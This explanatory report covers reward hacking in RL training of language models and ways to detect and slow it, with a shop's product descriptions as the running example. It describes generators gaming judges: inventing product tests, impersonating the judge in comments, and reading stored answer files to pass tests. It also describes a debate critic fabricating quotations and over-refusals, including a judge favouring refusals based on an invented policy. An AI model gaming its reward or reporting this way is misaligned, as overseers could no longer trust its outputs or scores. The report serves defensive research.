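Raters in an audit need enough time and the means to check claims. The shop's raters need the product data, or they will judge a claim about an invented test by how believable it sounds. The shop can also include descriptions with known errors to estimate how many its raters miss. Someone also has to act on what the raters find. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o before its launch, but the company gave more weight to good metrics.

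### Comparing the methods

The checks that need few resources can run throughout training, so people can spend their time reviewing outputs where the other signals diverge, along with a regular random sample in case those signals all fail together. The human audit hours below are based on the time limits that Wen and colleagues used.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
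| Hidden answer key | Questions with exact answers | Very low once the answers exist | Anything outside the key |
| Second judge | A stronger judge, preferably from another family | 20 times the training judge's price per token in *Rubric Dropout* | Blind spots that both judges share |
| Self-internalization gap | A rubric and the generator's probabilities | 3,000 extra responses per checkpoint, with no outside judge | Faults in the rubric |
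| Agent reading the logs | Outputs saved throughout training | One investigation per training run | Subtle or mixed habits, which remain untested |
| Human audit | Raters with time and sources | 20 to 67 hours for 400 outputs | Errors that persuade people |

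## How drift is slowed or prevented

An operator who finds that a generator is drifting can improve the scorer or optimize less hard against it. Spam filter operators have long improved their filters by retraining them on recent spam, and developers can do the same with a reward model.

### Retraining the scorer

A reward model learns from text that the generator wrote before training, so it becomes less reliable as the generator changes. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect new comparisons of the current generator's outputs, train a new reward model on them and train the generator again. If the shop's generator has begun to invent product tests, staff see those descriptions in the new comparisons and can rate them lower.

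Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF using the gold-standard design of Gao and colleagues. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy on these comparisons, then trained a generator with 410 million parameters against that proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran most variants with eight random seeds.

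Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the generator was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance, regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons from different rounds. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization at the end.

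Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, but it takes more computation each round, because the fourth reward model trains on four times as much data as the first. Four rounds require training on ten batches in total, compared with four if each model uses only the newest batch. Using only the newest batch, or a fixed-size sample from all of them, saved computation but gave lower gold scores.

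The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the original generator was most robust, though it discards whatever the generator has properly learned. When the researchers continued from the previous round's generator, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to output that had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters helped on average but didn't recover the runs that had drifted furthest. This is a reason for operators to keep early versions of a generator, since retraining a late one against a better scorer may not repair it.

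These models were tiny, and the labeller never tired or changed its standard. Human labellers cost money every round, and if a generator has learned to write errors that persuade people, they will label those errors as good and the next reward model will learn to reward them. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that the generator and scorer may together settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. They also report that scorers trained only on a model's own judgments often fail, so some human data remains necessary. For video, *CoRe* (2026) refits the reward model on the generator's current samples continuously throughout training instead of in rounds.

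### Several scorers at once

If different scorers make different mistakes, an output that fools one should fail with another. The first tests of this idea used ensembles of reward models, which combine several models' scores for each response. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. But *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data instead of the synthetic labels Coste and colleagues had used, found several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent.

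Generators can also drift when several language-model judges score them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained on GSM8K problems against several evaluators had a smoother reward than one trained against a single evaluator, but its accuracy collapsed late in training while the combined reward kept rising.

Zhou offers an explanation for how a panel of judges can come to accept more wrong answers even though the judges themselves haven't changed. Suppose three judges see no reference answer, and each independently accepts 30% of wrong answers that look implausible and 90% of wrong answers that look plausible. A panel that requires all three to agree then accepts about 3% of the implausible wrong answers and 73% of the plausible ones. If one in ten wrong answers looks plausible, the panel accepts about 10% of wrong answers overall. If training makes nine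 in ten look plausible, it accepts about 66%.

This problem also affects majority votes and averages. Zhou proved that it affects every rule for combining judgments in which one more judge accepting an answer can't count against it, as long as all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility.

The measurements fit the argument. In the run described earlier, the strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of wrong answers after self-play. The Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges added almost nothing. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% on average. Making the panel's verdict the training reward did not help either. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

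Three judges also cost roughly three times as much as one of the same size. The expense can still be worthwhile when the judges make different errors. It was worthwhile when several translation metrics chose the output together, although no generator had trained against that combination.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers even though it could solve 93% of the problems itself. Telling it to recompute each answer and reject if uncertain left its false-positive rate at 0.719. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, which was still visible, reduced the rate to 0.012.

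The first instruction failed because a judge that reads a worked solution tends to follow it, so its recalculation isn't independent. If the judge does reach its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. This gives a limit:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy.

With an accuracy of 0.93, the limit is 0.07. The rate of 0.719 is far above that limit, which shows the candidate's answer influenced the judge's calculation. The rate of 0.012 is well below it because two wrong answers to the same problem rarely match.

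Zhou also trained generators with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. This better judge prevented drift, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the generators' accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

Solving a problem takes longer than giving a verdict. In one of Zhou's experiments, the judge could use up to 2,048 tokens to solve a problem, compared with 256 for an ordinary verdict. The judge must also be able to do the task. In the programming test, the method backfired with the smallest judge, but with a judge of 8 billion parameters it narrowed the gap between approval and hidden test results from 0.378 to 0.227. A judge that makes the same mistake as the generator will still accept that mistake, a limitation noted in the title of Gozel's paper on commit-first judging.

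Essays are a harder case because they have no single correct answer. If the shop's judge wrote its own kettle description first, even an excellent description from the generator wouldn't match it word for word, and a looser comparison would again let text pass because it sounds plausible. The judge could still commit to definite facts, such as the kettle's capacity, before reading the generator's description. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended tasks might commit to a rubric or runnable tests, but leaves this to future work.

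Asking a judge for its reasons before its score is a milder change of order that works for any kind of text. When Wahi had a judge rate code on a five-point scale, this change raised its exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rewrites of the rubric had brought no lasting gain. But a model had produced most of the reference scores, and Wahi measured agreement on existing code, so the result doesn't show that the judge would be more reliable against a generator trained to get high scores from it.

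### Adding an opposing critic

A judge may miss an error that it would recognize if someone pointed it out. In debate training, a critic therefore argues against each answer before the judge decides.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticize them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes accepted it, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever it exposed an error that the judge would have missed.

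Accuracy on separate problems peaked at 0.747 with the critic and 0.726 without it. Training on correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts reached 0.773, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without it, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

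The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalizing critiques over a set limit, which they varied between 50 and 150 words. They think that without some such constraint, the critic will probably exploit the judge by default. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

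Instructions didn't keep the critic honest either. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so and rarely did late in training. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply.

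Debate is also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only about half of each batch to train the model to write solutions. Alternatives that need less compute did no better than having no critic. A critic that didn't train alongside the generator brought no improvement, and showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking.

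Kenton and colleagues cite a less favourable concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic won with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. They suggest the results differ because the problems in the Wells study were easier. Neither study covers writing without a definite answer. At the shop, a critic with access to the product data could object that they include no kettle test, but an objection to a description's tone would be much harder for the judge to check.

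### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric rewards the generator on the same criteria at every training step. If one of them is a clear layout, the generator can earn credit on every description by using the same stock headings. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method that removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so the stock headings earn credit only when the layout criterion remains. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

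Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout doesn't change which responses come out ahead on average. It shrinks every response's expected lead over its group by the same factor and adds noise. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the variance of the noise is

f(1 − f) × sum of (weight × difference from the group's average)².

Suppose two descriptions each lead their group by 3 points, one by 3 on a single criterion and the other by 1 on each of three criteria. The squared leads sum to 9 for the first and 3 for the second, so the first description's reward has three times the variance. Training should then reinforce one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. The paper offers this only as an intuition.

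The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, with and without dropout of about half the criteria. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, and it reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, while removing 60% made the late medical score slightly lower than it was with no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

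Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require a clear layout and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, the requirement disappears on only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved late scores further at every model size tested.

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge and barely changed the full-rubric score on the training questions. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Dropout also can't add criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

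### Looking for exploits before training

Finding missing criteria requires looking for bad responses that the rubric accepts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric asked only for the capital of France, so a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision added a check on location.

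Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.09% of cases on average, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy dropped to 71.69% when the model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response in full. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

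The researchers then trained three generators on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is only indirect evidence about drift, because the researchers didn't track a reference measure during training. Their final judge was also GPT-4.1, which had preferred refusals based on an invented policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Each rubric requires many model calls, but only once, before training. If the judge that confirms defects is wrong, its mistake can enter the rubric.

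Reward models have no written criteria to revise, so they need a different kind of repair. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful requests where the generator gave a harmful answer and the reward model also scored harmful text highly. More training in such cases would reinforce the fault. They therefore retrained the reward model first, on the failures they had found and ordinary preference data, then used it to retrain the generator.

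The search exposed a weakness in 63.5% of attempts on the original system and 4.3% on the repaired one. On HarmBench, a public safety test, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%, compared with 88% after training on a general safety dataset more than twice as large. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs. The share of harmless requests the generator refused also rose from 7% to 10%, and would have risen to 19% without examples that discouraged unnecessary refusals.

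The 4.3% covers only attacks the search can produce, which are single text messages built from a fixed catalogue of topics, roles and tactics. It also depends on a language-model judge, although three security researchers agreed with nearly all of its labels in a sample of 100. Liang and colleagues did not test whether a generator would drift again if trained much longer against the repaired reward model.

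Operators could also watch for exploits during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The second model also helped suppress exploits in areas it had not trained on. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the responses that training is reinforcing, turns any exploits it finds into penalties, and drops penalties that the generator no longer triggers. This keeps the list short but carries the same risk as deleting old SpamAssassin rules, since the generator might return to a trick that is no longer penalized.

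### Optimizing less

The simplest way to limit drift is to stop training sooner. In the medical runs of *Rubric Dropout*, ordinary training peaked almost as high as training with dropout, so stopping it at its peak would have worked almost as well and taken fewer than half of the 600 steps.

The right moment is hard to find without a reference measure or one of the stopping signals described earlier. If an operator has to guess, it is better to stop too early than too late. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues shows why. At c times the best distance from the starting generator, the share of the maximum gain that remains is

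c(1 − log c).

The generator gets 85% of the maximum gain at half the best distance, 61% at twice the best distance, and none at about 2.7 times it. These figures don't depend on the constants in the law. A KL penalty also limits the distance, but results conflict on whether it improves quality.

For best-of-n, the equivalent is to choose from fewer candidates. This sacrifices little quality when the scorer is poor. In Zhou's programming test, choosing from 16 programs instead of using a single one raised the share that worked by only two percentage points, so most of the extra computation went toward gaining the scorer's approval rather than producing working code. The loss is larger with a good scorer. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, the draft a perfect scorer selects has an average quality of 2.51 when chosen from 100 drafts but only 1.54 when chosen from ten.

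### Rules that overrule the judge

An operator can also let a judge recommend changes without giving it the final decision. Wahi's production systems use one language model to rewrite another's prompt and a third to review the edits. Fixed rules check every edit first, and the reviewer can't approve an edit they reject. After an approved edit, the system reruns its tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

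Wahi added these checks after an early prototype, while optimizing a judge's prompt, replaced the whole prompt, including the rubric, with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each one. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt. A rule that the output must contain the required ratings would have stopped the promotion.

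In about 50 rounds across ten test suites, the system rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three others contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands.

One kind of rule uses a test that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score signals cheating. Wahi discovered the value of such a test by accident, when an agent passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, including one with a nonsensical expected answer. The agent had found the answers in stored files. Without access to those files, it passed 68.1% of the cases.

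The fixed checks take almost no compute to run, but the repeated testing takes a lot. In one round with 100 cases, writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000 tokens, and running the tests took about 45 million. The system normally allows at most two changed instructions and one new example per round, which limits how quickly a prompt can overfit but also slows real improvement.

Rules catch only the problems their writers anticipated. If the shop rejects every description containing the word "tested", its generator can write that the kettle is "proven over ten years of daily use". A rule that compares the stated capacity with the product database is harder to evade, because rewording the sentence doesn't change the number.
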